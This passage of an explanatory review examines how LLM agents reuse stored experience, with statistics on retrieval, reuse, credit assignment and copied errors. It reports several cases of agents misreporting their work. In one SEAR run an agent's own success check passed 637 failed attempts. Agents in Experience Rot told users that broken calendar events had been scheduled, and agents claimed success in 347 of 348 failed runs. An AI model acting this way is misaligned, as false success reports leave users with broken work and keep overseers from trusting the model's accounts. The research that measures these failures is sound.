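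The rise in the late share in error-correcting episodes may also be noise. If a base model had 60 such episodes and retrieved three entries in each, it would have retrieved 180 entries. A late share of 13% would be about 23 entries, and 15% would be 27. That difference of about 4 entries is smaller than the standard deviation from random variation, which is about 4.5. A rise across several base models is somewhat stronger evidence, although all of them saw the same 400 patients. Some of these episodes are also chance reversals between two runs that no entry caused.

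A ratio below 1 isn't good evidence that late entries are worse, either. The system selects entries by how closely the text of their experience patterns matches the patient's description, not by how good their advice is. If late patterns are more general, as the physicians' ratings suggest, they may match any particular patient less closely, and the system could pass over a late entry even when its advice is better.

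The logs also record only that an entry was retrieved, not whether the agent used it. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) treats the quality of an entry's information, the agent's attributable use of it and the consequences as separate things to measure. In the one complete trajectory that Ren and colleagues publish, the patient was an elderly man with diabetes and sudden pain on the right side of the abdomen. The agent's search query already stated that imaging showed acute cholecystitis. One retrieved entry advised diagnosing cholecystitis in such patients even when blood tests are normal, and advised against MRCP, a detailed scan of the bile ducts, unless the ultrasound was inconclusive or there were signs of complications. The agent's next step was an MRCP, and its final diagnosis was cholecystitis. (The query mentions findings that appear in the printed trajectory only after that scan, so the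 printed order may not be the real one.) A retrieval log would record an entry retrieved in a successful case, although the agent had named the condition before reading the entry.

Cases like this may be common. *MemCredit* (2026) measures how much individual memories change web agents' results by intervening on those memories at particular decisions. In 86.9% of these interventions, the result didn't measurably change. If diagnostic agents are similar, most of the retrievals in DxEvolve's logs made no difference to the diagnosis, and the few that mattered could have drawn on a very different mix of early and late entries.

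### Entries from failed cases

Ren and colleagues also labelled each retrieved entry by whether the agent had diagnosed its source case correctly. Entries from misdiagnosed cases made up a significantly larger share of retrievals in error-correcting episodes than across all test cases. They call this an "error-driven dividend" and suggest that lessons from mistakes contribute more to later gains than lessons from successes.

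There is good reason to expect this, because an entry from a failure records a mistake that the base model makes, along with the correction. That may be more useful than a description of something the model already does well. In the ReasoningBank experiment, adding entries from failures raised the success rate on shopping tasks, which is consistent with this expectation.

But the difficulty of the cases could produce the same pattern even if every entry were equally useful. A patient with unusual symptoms is more likely to be misdiagnosed, so entries from such patients more often come from failures. When a similar patient appears among the test cases, the similarity search retrieves those entries. The version without a store is also likely to misdiagnose that patient, which leaves an error for DxEvolve to correct. An invented example with 200 test patients and one retrieved entry for each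 shows how large this effect can be.

| Test patients | Wrong without the store | Corrected with the store | Share of retrieved entries from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 5 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 hard | 50 | 20 | 50% |

Here the store corrects 40% of errors in both groups, whatever kind of entry the agent retrieves. Entries from failures make up 27.5% of retrieved entries across all 200 patients but about 46% among the 22 corrected patients, because 20 of those 22 are hard and the agent retrieves entries from failures more often for hard patients. This makes entries from failures look much more effective than other entries, although both kinds correct errors at the same rate.

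A fairer comparison would include only patients whom the version without a store misdiagnosed, and would test whether entries from failures were more common among those DxEvolve corrected than among those it still got wrong. In the example, the share is 46% in both groups, which correctly shows no advantage. Ren and colleagues used all test cases as the comparison group, so their result doesn't show whether entries from failures are more useful or only match patients of different difficulty.

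*When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) found a related problem in simulations where the true usefulness of every memory was known. The method scores each memory by how often the agent succeeds after retrieving it. When retrieval was random, the scores ranked memories well, and their correlation with true usefulness was 0.89. When task difficulty affected both retrieval and success, the correlation fell to about −0.33, so more useful memories tended to get lower scores. Among hard tasks alone, the correlation was weakly positive, at about 0.14. Difficulty made useful memories look bad in that simulation because the agent often failed when it retrieved them. It could have the opposite effect in DxEvolve and make entries from failures look good, because the analysis singles out cases where there was an error to correct.

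*MemCredit* reports that the average benefit of a memory was 0.176 when the agent had just run into a failure on its current task, and 0.029 otherwise. The comparison does not account for whether the memory itself came from a failure. It suggests that a memory helps more when the agent is already having difficulty, and the same may be true of entries that DxEvolve retrieves for difficult patients.

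### How late entries could have improved

The improving loop described earlier requires the agent to consult its existing entries while it works through the source cases. Ren and colleagues' description suggests that the agent did this, though they don't state it. They call the store a "growing long-term memory" and present the prompt that requires a search of the store as the one used in all experiments.

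If the agent didn't consult earlier entries, the difference in ratings must come from the order of the cases or from chance. If it did, late entries could have improved because, for example, good advice may have led the agent to request better tests, which gave the distilling model more findings to work with and more tests it was allowed to recommend. This effect is probably limited, because the model also received the true diagnosis and the clinicians' test orders, which were just as informative for the first case as for the last.

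The other possibility is that the distilling model imitates earlier entries. It reads the agent's steps and their results, which would include the entries the agent retrieved. When it writes a new entry, it could copy their style, such as a clear condition followed by a next step. Late entries would then be easier to act on and less tied to one patient, but their medical content would be much the same. This matches the difference Ren and colleagues describe, though they don't test the explanation.

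A better agent would also make fewer mistakes on the source cases, so fewer of the late entries would come from failures. If lessons from failures are more valuable, as Ren and colleagues suggest, this would lower the average value of the late entries. It could also raise or lower the ratings, because the prompt gives the model different instructions for correct and incorrect cases. Comparing early and late entries separately for successes and failures would remove this problem.

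Treating cases 1–300 as the early period may have hidden some improvement in the entries. The agent's store was empty at the first case but could have held 299 entries by the 300th. If new entries improve most while the store is small, as in the feedback model described earlier, many of the "early" entries had already benefited from those before them. Comparing only the first 20 or 30 entries with the late ones could show a larger difference.

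The blinded ratings are the strongest evidence left after these checks. They are modest evidence that late entries were somewhat better written and easier to reuse, in one sequence of cases and with the correct diagnoses supplied. They don't establish that accumulated experience caused the improvement, or that it led to more correct diagnoses. The retrieval figures would add support only if the early entries' share turned out to be clearly lower. Ren and colleagues have released their code, and credentialed researchers can obtain the Boston records, so others could rerun the agent and count the retrievals of early entries.

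## What records of reuse show

DxEvolve's retrieval logs show which entries the agent received, but not whether it acted on them or whether they helped. Finding that out requires tracking four events for each entry on each later task. The table illustrates these events with the accounting agent's lesson about page controls, applied to a new task of adding up staff hours.

| Event | What happens in the example | Evidence needed |
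|---|---|---|
| Available | The store holds the lesson when the task begins | A dated copy of the store |
| Retrieved | The system puts the lesson in the agent's context | The retrieval log |
| Materially used | The agent looks for page controls because of the lesson | A trace in the agent's work, or different behaviour without the lesson |
| Useful | The list has several pages, and the agent would otherwise have stopped at the first | A better result with the lesson than without it |

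Retrieving a lesson doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it, or that using it will help. An agent that always looks for page controls gains nothing from a lesson telling it to, even if it reads the lesson every time. An agent that looks because of the lesson but finds only one page has used the lesson without benefiting. The point where a lesson fails also suggests how to fix it. If the system never retrieves a good lesson, the search or the lesson's description needs work. If the agent reads the lesson and ignores it, the advice may be too vague.

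Actual use of a stored entry is easiest to detect when the entry is a small program, because the agent has to import or call it. Use of written advice is harder to detect, because the advice can change what an agent does without its words appearing in the output. The most general test is to rerun the task several times without the entry, since chance alone can change a result.

### Counting reuse

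Raw totals favour old entries, which have had more time to accumulate retrievals. A fairer measure is retrievals per opportunity,

$$\frac{r_i}{o_i},$$

where $o_i$ is the number of later tasks for which entry $i$ was available and $r_i$ is the number of those tasks on which the system retrieved it. Suppose an early entry has 30 retrievals over 900 later tasks and a late one has 6 over 100. The early entry has five times as many retrievals, but its rate is 3.3% and the late entry's is 6%.

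That difference could still be luck, since an entry with a true rate of 3.3% would get six or more retrievals in 100 tasks about one time in eight. The two rates also cover different periods: the early entry spent part of its 900 tasks in a small store with few competitors, while the late entry always had many. Comparing both entries over the same final 100 tasks removes this problem. The formula also works with material uses in place of retrievals.

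A second measure is the number of distinct tasks an entry has helped,

$$h_i = \left|\{t : U(i,t) > 0\}\right|,$$

where $U(i,t)$ is the change in reward from adding entry $i$ on task $t$, averaged over repeated runs. A skill that an agent calls five times during one task has helped at most one task. Even this count can flatter an entry if the tasks are near-copies of each other, so it makes sense to count task types as well.

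The share of the store ever used is the number of entries used at least once divided by the total number of entries. This share tends to be lower for late entries because they have had fewer chances to be used. An entry with a 1% chance of being used on each task has a 63% chance of being used at least once within 100 tasks, and is almost certain to be used within 900.

This share also counts an entry with one use the same as an entry with a thousand. The effective number of entries corrects for that. If $p_i$ is entry $i$'s share of all uses, the effective number is

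$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

Four skills with equal shares of reuse have an effective number of four. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy (using natural logs) is 0.94 and the effective number is about 2.6.

*Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to a training method in which one language model writes practice tasks and another solves them. Each skill is a guide to writing a particular kind of task. After five rounds, 86 skills had each produced at least one accepted task, and the effective number was 46. These figures describe the variety of the training material, not reuse by a fixed agent, because training changes the weights of both models. The sampling rule also selects rarely tried skills more often, which produces some of the evenness across skills.

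The effective number of reused entries usually rises as a store grows, so a rise is weak evidence that the entries are improving. A fall could mean that the agent has found a few excellent entries that replace many poor ones, or that the search keeps returning the same entries regardless of quality.

### Libraries with almost no reuse

Two systems from 2023 and 2024 show how far accuracy and reuse can diverge. TroVE answers maths questions by writing Python programs and saves helper functions for later questions. LEGO-Prover turns proofs written in English into formal proofs that the program Isabelle can check. It saves lemmas, small proved results that can serve as steps in larger proofs. Their developers reported higher accuracy than earlier methods and credited much of the gain to the growing libraries. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) checked how often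 the systems reused what they had saved.

LEGO-Prover learned over 20,000 lemmas. Its developers released logs of the final attempt at each problem it solved, 495 solutions in all. Only 1,233 lemmas, about 6%, appeared in the prompts for those attempts, though the system may have retrieved more in failed attempts, which the logs leave out. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then looked for each lemma in the solutions in two ways. A verbatim match required the lemma's full text, while a match by name required only its name, so the rest could have been edited.

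LEGO-Prover often writes a lemma for the problem it is trying to solve, so finding the lemma in that problem's proof doesn't show that it was reused from an earlier problem. A lemma therefore counted as reused only if it appeared in solutions to at least two problems. By this standard, one lemma was reused verbatim and six were reused by name. None appeared in a third solution.

No logs were available for TroVE, so the system was run again on 3,201 test questions. Its final libraries contained 15 functions, not counting imports of standard Python packages. Correct solutions reused only two functions, a test for perfect squares (once) and a test for prime numbers (twice).

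TroVE's accuracy came from sampling many answers and voting, which helps even without a library. For each question, TroVE writes 15 programs and picks the most common answer. Five programs ignore the library, five create a new function and five use a saved one. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues replaced the five that use saved functions with more of the other two kinds, accuracy rose on three of the four subjects they tested, including from 25.8% to 29.0% on number questions. The original comparisons hadn't separated the effect of the library from that of the extra attempts.

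In a similar test of LEGO-Prover, every problem had its own library, so no lemma could pass from one problem to another. This restricted version solved only one problem fewer than the full system. The test covered just 12 problems, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, followed up with more problems, newer models and a measure of loose use, which they call soft use. This measure could detect a lemma that had served as a model for part of a proof without appearing in it word for word. Take a lemma with $n$ tokens, which here are the pieces of text between spaces. Let $d$ be the smallest number of them that someone would have to delete or replace for the lemma to appear in the solution, in the right order but possibly with other text in between. Written so that 1 is a perfect match, the measure is

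$$1 - \frac{d}{n}.$$

If a proof changes 5 of a lemma's 20 tokens and keeps the rest, the score is 0.75.

Proofs in the same formal language always share some wording, so the scores need a baseline. The researchers used lemmas that LEGO-Prover had written but had not retrieved into the prompt for that attempt. Retrieved lemmas scored high against a single solution more often than the baseline lemmas did, which is evidence that the system drew on the retrieved lemmas. When the same lemma had to match two solutions, retrieved lemmas did no better than the baseline.

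The results for verbatim and by-name matches were similar. The table gives totals over three runs.

| Model and share of test problems | Solutions | Containing a retrieved lemma verbatim | Containing a retrieved lemma's name | Lemmas reused verbatim / by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | 43 | 2 | 9 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 21 | 4 | 6 | 0 / 0 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 20 | 0 | 5 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 100% | 189 | 13 | 47 | 0 / 1 |

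A quarter of GPT-4o-mini's solutions contained the name of a retrieved lemma, but only one lemma was used twice, and it appeared in a faulty step that an automatic repair replaced. Retrieval is partly responsible. For some problems, the system retrieved only lemmas that it retrieved for no other problem, which made reuse impossible.

LEGO-Prover still appeared to improve accuracy with the stronger models. Given the same number of attempts, GPT-4o solved 29.3% of problems with LEGO-Prover and 23.1% with a simpler method that has no library. But each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much, because the system also runs processes that write and refine lemmas. On an equal budget, LEGO-Prover got only 9 attempts for every 50 by the simpler method, and its success rate fell to 23.8%, a difference from 23.1% that is within the normal variation between runs. With o3-mini, LEGO-Prover solved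 27.8% of problems given the same number of attempts but only 15.3% on an equal budget, compared with 19.4% for the simpler method.

These studies are strong evidence that two systems didn't build reusable libraries, but much weaker evidence about agents in general. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that the maths questions were too varied for saved functions to be useful, and that Python's standard packages already covered what the questions had in common. The models were also much weaker than current ones.

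### Reuse in newer systems

Reuse is far more common in systems from 2026, partly because researchers now test them on tasks with more in common. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 126 deliberately repetitive tasks. A task might require the same analysis of five code repositories. The agent can save a series of tool calls as a program, called a skill, and has separate commands for saving, fetching, listing and executing skills. The logs therefore show whether the agent looked at a skill or ran it, and whether the run succeeded.

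GPT-5.2 succeeded on 114 of the 126 tasks when it could save skills and on 109 when it couldn't. On tasks it solved under both conditions, saving skills reduced token use by 79%, so the main benefit was efficiency. The benchmark's reuse rate is the average number of times the agent runs each saved skill. Running a skill on five repositories within one task counts as five runs, so a high rate could come entirely from repetition within tasks.

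*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework and benchmark for agents that learn to control robots, shows reuse across tasks more clearly. For each task, the agent writes a control program, tests it in simulation and revises it. The system then saves parts of the best program as skills, along with written notes. Later programs import the skills they need, so their code shows which ones they use. Each model completed several lineages, which are full runs in which an agent builds up its store from the start. In each lineage, the agent worked through three sets of easier tasks before reaching RoboLab, a set of 105 tasks in cluttered scenes with a different simulator.

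On the first half of RoboLab, the three lineages of Claude Opus 5 reused 202 different skills in 660 imports. The other models reused between 26 and 126 skills. Some of Opus's skills were useful well beyond the tasks they came from. It wrote one for gripping a bowl by the rim, because the bowl was wider than the robot's gripper, and 66 later programs imported it. Twelve skills from the earlier simulator, all general routines for moving the arm and gripping objects, appeared in 52% of Opus's RoboLab programs.

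Use was very uneven, with the most popular tenth of skills accounting for 40–68% of uses. In a library of 200 used skills, the effective number would be at most about 147 if that share were 40% and 76 if it were 68%. The final programs imported only 16–21% of the skill modules in a lineage. Some of the rest were outdated rather than failures. In each lineage, newer versions had replaced between 96 and 133 skills, and later programs had little reason to import the old ones.

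Import counts can also miss much of a store's influence. DeepSeek-v4-flash never reused 51–71% of the skills it wrote, and only 34% of its programs for the LIBERO-PRO tasks imported any saved code. Yet its success rate on those tasks was 18 points higher with the store than without it. The agent could also read the saved notes, which import counts don't capture. Wang and colleagues found traces of such notes in 83–93% of Opus's programs, which contained names from inherited notes that were absent from matching programs written without a store.

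One estimate of a skill's usefulness is its *lift*, the success rate of programs that import it minus that of programs that don't. Of the 42 Opus skills with at least three uses, 38 had positive lift. This is encouraging, but lift also depends on which tasks a skill is for. Opus succeeded on 81% of RoboLab tasks with blocks and 55% of those with mugs and bowls. A skill for handling blocks could therefore have positive lift even if it didn't help, and a useful skill for mugs could have negative lift.

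A heavily used entry can do serious harm. In a separate experiment where agents practised without an outside judge, the agent in one Opus run wrote a program to check whether it had put an object in the right place. The program reported success on 699 later attempts, but 637 of them (91%) had failed. Because the agent stopped whenever the check passed, it never tried to grip the object again in those 637 attempts. The run's success rate was 4.6%, against 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs with the same setup. Judged by number of uses alone, the program would look like one of the run's most successful entries.

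The SEAR result that most resembles maturation comes from Kimi-k3. In its first seven steps on RoboLab, it did 26 points worse with its store than without it, but from step 28 onwards it did 24 to 35 points better. Both conditions covered the same tasks, so a drop in difficulty alone doesn't explain the change.

But growing coverage might explain it. Kimi-k3 started with skills from another simulator, some of which may have misled it at first, and then added skills written for RoboLab. Later tasks may also have been more like the tasks before them. As with DxEvolve, testing equal numbers of early and late entries would show whether the skills themselves improved.

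All of these records come from laboratory benchmarks, where the designers decide how often a task or part of a task recurs. For a deployed agent, that depends on what its users need. An accounting agent might repeat the same few jobs every month and get most of its value from a handful of entries, while a general office assistant might rarely see the same problem twice. To show how often reuse was possible, usage records from deployed agents would have to include the tasks for which no entry was relevant.

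### A curator that learns to revise

*SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model, the *curator*, which can insert, update or delete skills in the agent's store after each task. The researchers trained the curator but kept the agent's own model fixed. They rewarded the curator equally for the agent's success on later, related tasks and for issuing valid commands, and less for good content and a short store. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the agent succeeded 61.2% of the time with the trained curator, 53.1% with the same curator before training and 47.9% with no memory.

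Ouyang and colleagues report four measures of how the agent uses skills:

- the share of tasks on which it uses at least one skill;
- its success rate on those tasks;
- the share of the store that it ever uses;
- the average number of skills it uses per task.

With SkillOS, the agent used skills on every ALFWorld task and succeeded more often than the baseline. It also used a larger share of the store but fewer skills per task. Together, these last two results suggest that the curator wrote fewer useless skills and that the agent needed less material for any one task.

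The success rate on tasks where the agent used skills is harder to interpret. The SkillOS agent used skills on every task, so this figure is its overall success rate. The baseline's figure covers only the tasks on which it chose to use a skill, which may have been easier or harder than average. A fair comparison would use the same tasks for both.

Early in training, the curator almost always inserted new skills. Later it updated existing ones more and more often, while deletions remained rare. Early stores contained mostly skills for particular tasks, and later ones had more general strategies for checking work or changing plans.

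No single store went through this change from collecting experience to refining it. Each training step starts with an empty store and a new group of related tasks, and only the curator's updated weights carry over. Training therefore improved $\mathcal{U}$, the rule in the upkeep formula from the start that turns one version of the store into the next. The change shows that a model can learn to maintain experience better, not that experience improves as it accumulates.

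Researchers could test the second claim by freezing the trained curator, following one store through a long series of tasks, and comparing each skill's current version with its first. Counting updates wouldn't be enough, since a curator can revise a skill many times without improving it.

### Crediting entries with later successes

Some systems use their own records to decide which entries to keep. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Remember Me, Refine Me*, describe one called ReMe, which retrieves five entries for each task and keeps a running score for every entry. If the system has retrieved an entry $r$ times and $s$ of those retrievals contributed to a success, the entry's utility score is

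$$\frac{s}{r}.$$

ReMe deletes an entry once $r$ is at least 5 and the score is 0.5 or lower. Cao and colleagues tested this rule on 150 tasks that require the agent to call software functions, with four attempts at each task. Deletion barely changed the average success rate, from 45.0% to 45.2%. The share of tasks solved at least once rose from 64.7% to 68.0%, a gain of about five tasks.

The score mixes an entry's usefulness with the difficulty of the tasks on which the system retrieves it, the weakness that Simsek found in simulations. Without a comparison run, task success is the only sign that an entry contributed.

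| Entry | Success without it | Success with it | True benefit | Expected score | Chance of deletion after five retrievals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, for easy tasks | 80% | 80% | None | 0.8 | 6% |
| B, for hard tasks | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 0.4 | 68% |

The rule will probably keep the worthless entry and delete the one that doubles the agent's success rate. Over time, the store would fill with advice for tasks the agent could already do. Its average utility score would rise, and people could easily mistake that for maturation.

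A fixed threshold makes this worse on difficult benchmarks. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated everyday apps, ReMe with its smallest model succeeded on 24.7% of tasks. A typical entry there would score about 0.25, so the rule would tend to delete it soon after its fifth retrieval, whatever its quality. Credit is also hard to divide among the five entries retrieved for a successful task, because the score doesn't record which ones helped. A useless entry scores higher if the system often retrieves it alongside a good one.

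A better score would subtract what the agent achieves on the same tasks without the entry:

$$\frac{1}{r}\sum_{t}\left(y_t^{\text{with}} - y_t^{\text{without}}\right),$$

where the sum covers the $r$ tasks on which the system retrieved the entry, and $y_t$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Entry A would then have an expected score of 0 and entry B a score of 0.2. The extra runs double the cost, and five retrievals would still be far too few. With one run of each kind per task, the standard error for entry B after five retrievals is about 0.28, which is larger than the benefit itself. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 40 retrievals, and most entries in the stores described here would never reach that number.

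## Errors corrected, errors caused and errors left

Stored experience can correct some of an agent's errors and cause others. To see both effects, researchers need to run each task with and without the store. Each task then has one of four outcomes: the agent succeeds both times, fails both times, succeeds only with the store, or succeeds only without it.

| | Right with experience | Wrong with experience |
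|---|---|---|
| **Right without experience** | Right in both | Broken |
| **Wrong without experience** | Corrected | Wrong in both |

A corrected task is the same thing as an error-correcting episode in the DxEvolve study. With $c$ corrected tasks, $b$ broken ones and $N$ tasks in total, the *net correction* is

$$\frac{c-b}{N}.$$

The share of tasks where experience corrects an error, minus the share where it causes one, equals the success rate with experience minus the success rate without it. Tasks that are right in both cases or wrong in both don't affect the difference.

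*McNemar's test* checks whether a net correction could be luck, and it uses only the corrected and broken tasks. If experience makes no difference, a task that changes is as likely to change in one direction as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that $c+b$ fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed counts:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=\max(c,b)}^{c+b}\binom{c+b}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{c+b},$$

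with a maximum of 1.

*One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026) gives unusually complete counts for a small coding agent on 98 tasks from real software projects. When the agent's conversation grew too long and the system cut it, one version showed the model a helper agent's latest finding again. The finding came from the same task, so the paper doesn't test lessons carried from one task to another, but the statistics work the same way.

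| Tasks | Right in both | Corrected | Broken | Wrong in both | Net correction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 48 | 24 | 5 | 1 | 18 | +8.3 points | 0.22 |
| Next 50 | 17 | 1 | 6 | 26 | −10.0 points | 0.125 |
| All 98 | 41 | 6 | 7 | 44 | −1.0 points | 1.0 |

In the first 48 tasks, the reminder seemed to correct five errors and cause one. But six fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly more than a fifth of the time, and in the next 50 tasks the reminder caused more errors than it corrected.

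Many papers give only the two success rates, which determine $c-b$ but not $c$ or $b$ separately. These rates can still put an upper limit on the p-value. In *AdMem* (2026), the memory system solved 441 of 707 tasks and an agent without memory solved 388, so $c-b=53$. The p-value is highest if as many tasks as possible changed, which here means 319 corrected and 266 broken, and in that case it is about 0.03.

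### Corrections that happen by chance

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. If an agent solves each of 100 tasks half the time and experience has no effect, the chance that a task is wrong without experience and right with it is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. About 25 tasks will look corrected, and another 25 will look broken. Reporting only the corrected tasks would make it seem that experience fixed half of the agent's roughly 50 errors.

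Renor measured this effect by running the agent twice without the reminder on the first 48 tasks. The outcome changed on nine tasks, or 19%. The second run solved six tasks that the first had failed and failed three that the first had solved, so the score rose 6.3 points even though neither run used the reminder. The second run also solved all five tasks that the reminder had seemed to correct.

Reporting the rates of correction and harm side by side is also misleading, because they have different denominators. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* paired memories with tasks at random, and a simple text-matching check found a link in 285 pairs. Without the memory, the model was wrong in 220 of these and right in 65. Adding the memory corrected 15.5% of the wrong cases (about 34) and broke 10.8% of the right ones (about 7). Subtracting one rate from the other gives 4.7 points, but the net correction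 was about 27 of the 285 pairs, or 9.5 points. Where the check found no link, adding the memory still corrected 10.1% of wrong cases, so some of the 15.5% probably has little to do with what the memory contained.

Repeated runs solve the problem if researchers apply a strict rule for counting a task as corrected. A majority vote isn't strict enough, because on a borderline task the vote is still equally likely to go either way. Suppose instead that the agent attempts each task ten times in each condition, and a task counts as corrected only if the agent solves it at most twice without experience and at least eight times with it. Useless experience would then appear to correct about 0.3 out of 100 borderline tasks instead of 25.

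The simplest way to measure the net correction is to average each task's runs in each condition and compare the averages. Over 100 borderline tasks, the standard error is about 7 points with one run of each task per condition and about 2 points with ten. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) uses this method with three runs of each task per condition, comparing 40 pairs of task averages.

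To study corrected errors, researchers can take the tasks that an agent failed in one set of runs without stored experience and rerun them both with and without it. The reruns without it show how many of those tasks the agent would have passed anyway.

Repeating tasks with the same store doesn't remove all random variation. *AdMem* points out that tasks sharing a store aren't independent, because one entry that generalises badly can cause failures on many later tasks. McNemar's test treats them as independent, so it can make a result look more certain than it is.

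### Errors that agents copy from the store

Copying is the best documented explanation for tasks that stay broken after repeated runs. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* uses the term *experience-following* for agents' tendency to reproduce the output of similar stored tasks. The study tested one agent that wrote code to answer questions about health records, one that planned short driving routes and one that identified network attacks. For the health-records agent, the study compared the text of the tasks and used a plagiarism detector to compare the code.

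Those similarity scores are suggestive but not conclusive. Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so an agent might produce similar output without reading the stored record. The curves also plot running averages over one sequence of tasks, and two running averages can rise together for unrelated reasons.

Two interventions on the driving agent are better evidence. In the comparison described earlier, the agent that stored everything fell further and further behind a version with correct routes in its store. In the second, the researchers added random errors to the starting records and stopped the agent from adding new records. Its performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks.

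The next table compares rules for managing the store. The fixed store holds 100 to 180 starting records. The strict test compares each result with the true answer, which a deployed agent usually doesn't have.

| Rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed store | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
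| Add what passes the strict test | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Strict test, and delete records with poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Strict test, and also delete rarely used records | 42.9% | 49.8% | 63.5% |

Adding everything was worse than adding nothing for two of the agents and made almost no difference to the third. Selective adding and deleting scored about 10 points higher on average than adding everything, according to the paper. With the strict test and both kinds of deletion, the three agents gained 30, 17 and 3.5 points. With a language model as the judge, the changes were +16, +3 and −6 points.

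Later work confirms that agents copy from experience, and shows that experience can cause errors even if it was correct when the agent stored it. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, had six models use a calendar, a task list and a mail program, then changed one detail of a program without announcing it. In one case, the calendar's "attendees" field became "guests". The agent could see the new name in the tool description, but if it had scheduled an event before, it wrote "attendees" again. The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and saved an event with no participants. The agent then told the user that it had scheduled the event.

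The same final task ran with valid experience, with out-of-date experience and with none, which removes the doubt about similar tasks. When the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, success was 63% without experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with out-of-date experience. The net correction was therefore +37 points or −40 points, depending only on whether the program had changed. In a related test, success with out-of-date experience fell as the experience grew, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten.

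These failures are hard to notice from an agent's own reports. With complete documentation, the agent reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs. An agent that judges its own work this way could store those failures as good examples. Announcing the update barely helped, but telling the agent to read back what the program had saved raised success from 46% to 91% with complete documentation and from 23% to 69% without it. This instruction more than doubled the number of model calls.

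*MemDoctor* (2026) measured copying by planting errors in an agent's memory of long conversations with images. Changing a stored value raised the failure rate by 43 points over a control, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted the altered record. The increase was 68 points when the agent had no other evidence for the answer, but 10 points when other records or images still supported the right one. This suggests that a larger memory can help even if its entries are no better, because a second, independent record can limit the damage from a bad one.

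A copied error does more lasting harm if the agent writes it back into the store. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) separated two ways an error can persist through a conversation: memory updates and the effect of earlier answers on later questions. Memory updates usually contributed more. Repairing them worked better than repairing only the other route, and repairing both removed nearly all of the remaining error.

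One response is to stop storing written lessons. Wang and colleagues, who described error reproduction, built an agent that keeps its raw trajectories, writes guidance for each task when needed and then discards it. Discarding the guidance instead of keeping it for later tasks raised success in all four comparisons, by 3 to 28 points. Part of that gain may come from no longer reusing poor guidance directly, so the gain doesn't measure how often errors were reproduced in new lessons. Written lessons were still better than no memory. Averaged over nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents that kept only written lessons succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 41% for agents with no memory and 54% for those that kept only trajectories.

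Correct experience also has drawbacks, as in the utility problem. In Renor's experiment, the added instructions and notes took up about 2,000 tokens of every request. On one set of machines, the system had to cut the agent's conversation 45 times with the reminder and 23 times without it.

### Errors left after many rounds of revision

A paired table shows how many tasks the agent got wrong in both conditions, but not why. The store may have had nothing relevant, the agent may have ignored a relevant entry, or it may have used the entry and failed anyway. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues sorted failures this way in *Agent Plasticity* (2026), for agents that learned to play games.

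Each agent had a fixed base model and a store of Python tools, strategies and notes. It played a set of training games, starting each one with an empty conversation and access to the store. The same model then reviewed those games and revised the store. New code had to pass basic checks before it entered the store, and if every attempt at a revision failed them, the agent kept the old store.

Chess, Go on a small board and Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board, had 20 rounds. In the harder chess condition, each round had 16 training games, 12 held-out games against opponents of similar strength and 12 against a stronger one. The model revised the store without access to the held-out games or their scores. NetHack, a long dungeon game, had 40 rounds of ten new games each, which were used to measure the current store before the model learned from them.

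| Game | Model | Early held-out score | Late held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, harder condition | Claude Fable 5 | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Chess, harder condition | Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 66.4% |
| Chess, harder condition | GPT-5.6 Sol | near 0% | 36.9% |
| Go | Claude Fable 5 | 20% | 80% |
| Go | Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 10–25% |
| Hex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40% | 77.5% |
| NetHack | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 2,000 points | about 6,000 points |
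| NetHack | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 570 points | about 420 points |

The late chess scores are averages over rounds 16 to 20. Several other models stayed near their starting chess scores, and a few got worse. Claude Opus 5 improved a lot at Go until a mistake in a tool it wrote in the final round sharply lowered its score. Gains against stronger opponents were usually smaller or less consistent, although Fable 5 rose from 0% to 50% in Go.

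These large gains on games the model hadn't reviewed are good evidence that some stores became more useful. But individual scores are uncertain. Fable 5's starting chess score is based on only 12 games, so a single win changes it by more than 8 points and its standard error is up to 14 points.

Singh and colleagues define *plasticity* as the gain in held-out score per unit of learning cost. If $S_t$ is the score after round $t$ and $C_T$ is the total cost of the training games and revisions up to round $T$, then

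$$P_T = \frac{S_T - S_0}{C_T}.$$

They measure cost in thousands of dollars of model use. Because $P_T$ keeps falling after an agent stops improving, their main measure stops the clock earlier. They fit a smooth, rising curve $\hat{S}(C)$ to the scores and find $C^*$, the cost of the first round at which the curve has completed 90% of its rise. The measure is then

$$P^{\text{sat}} = \frac{\hat{S}(C^*) - S_0}{C^*}.$$

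For Opus 5.5 in NetHack, a fitted gain of 66.25 points on a rescaled score cost about $1,073, which gives 61.75 points per $1,000.

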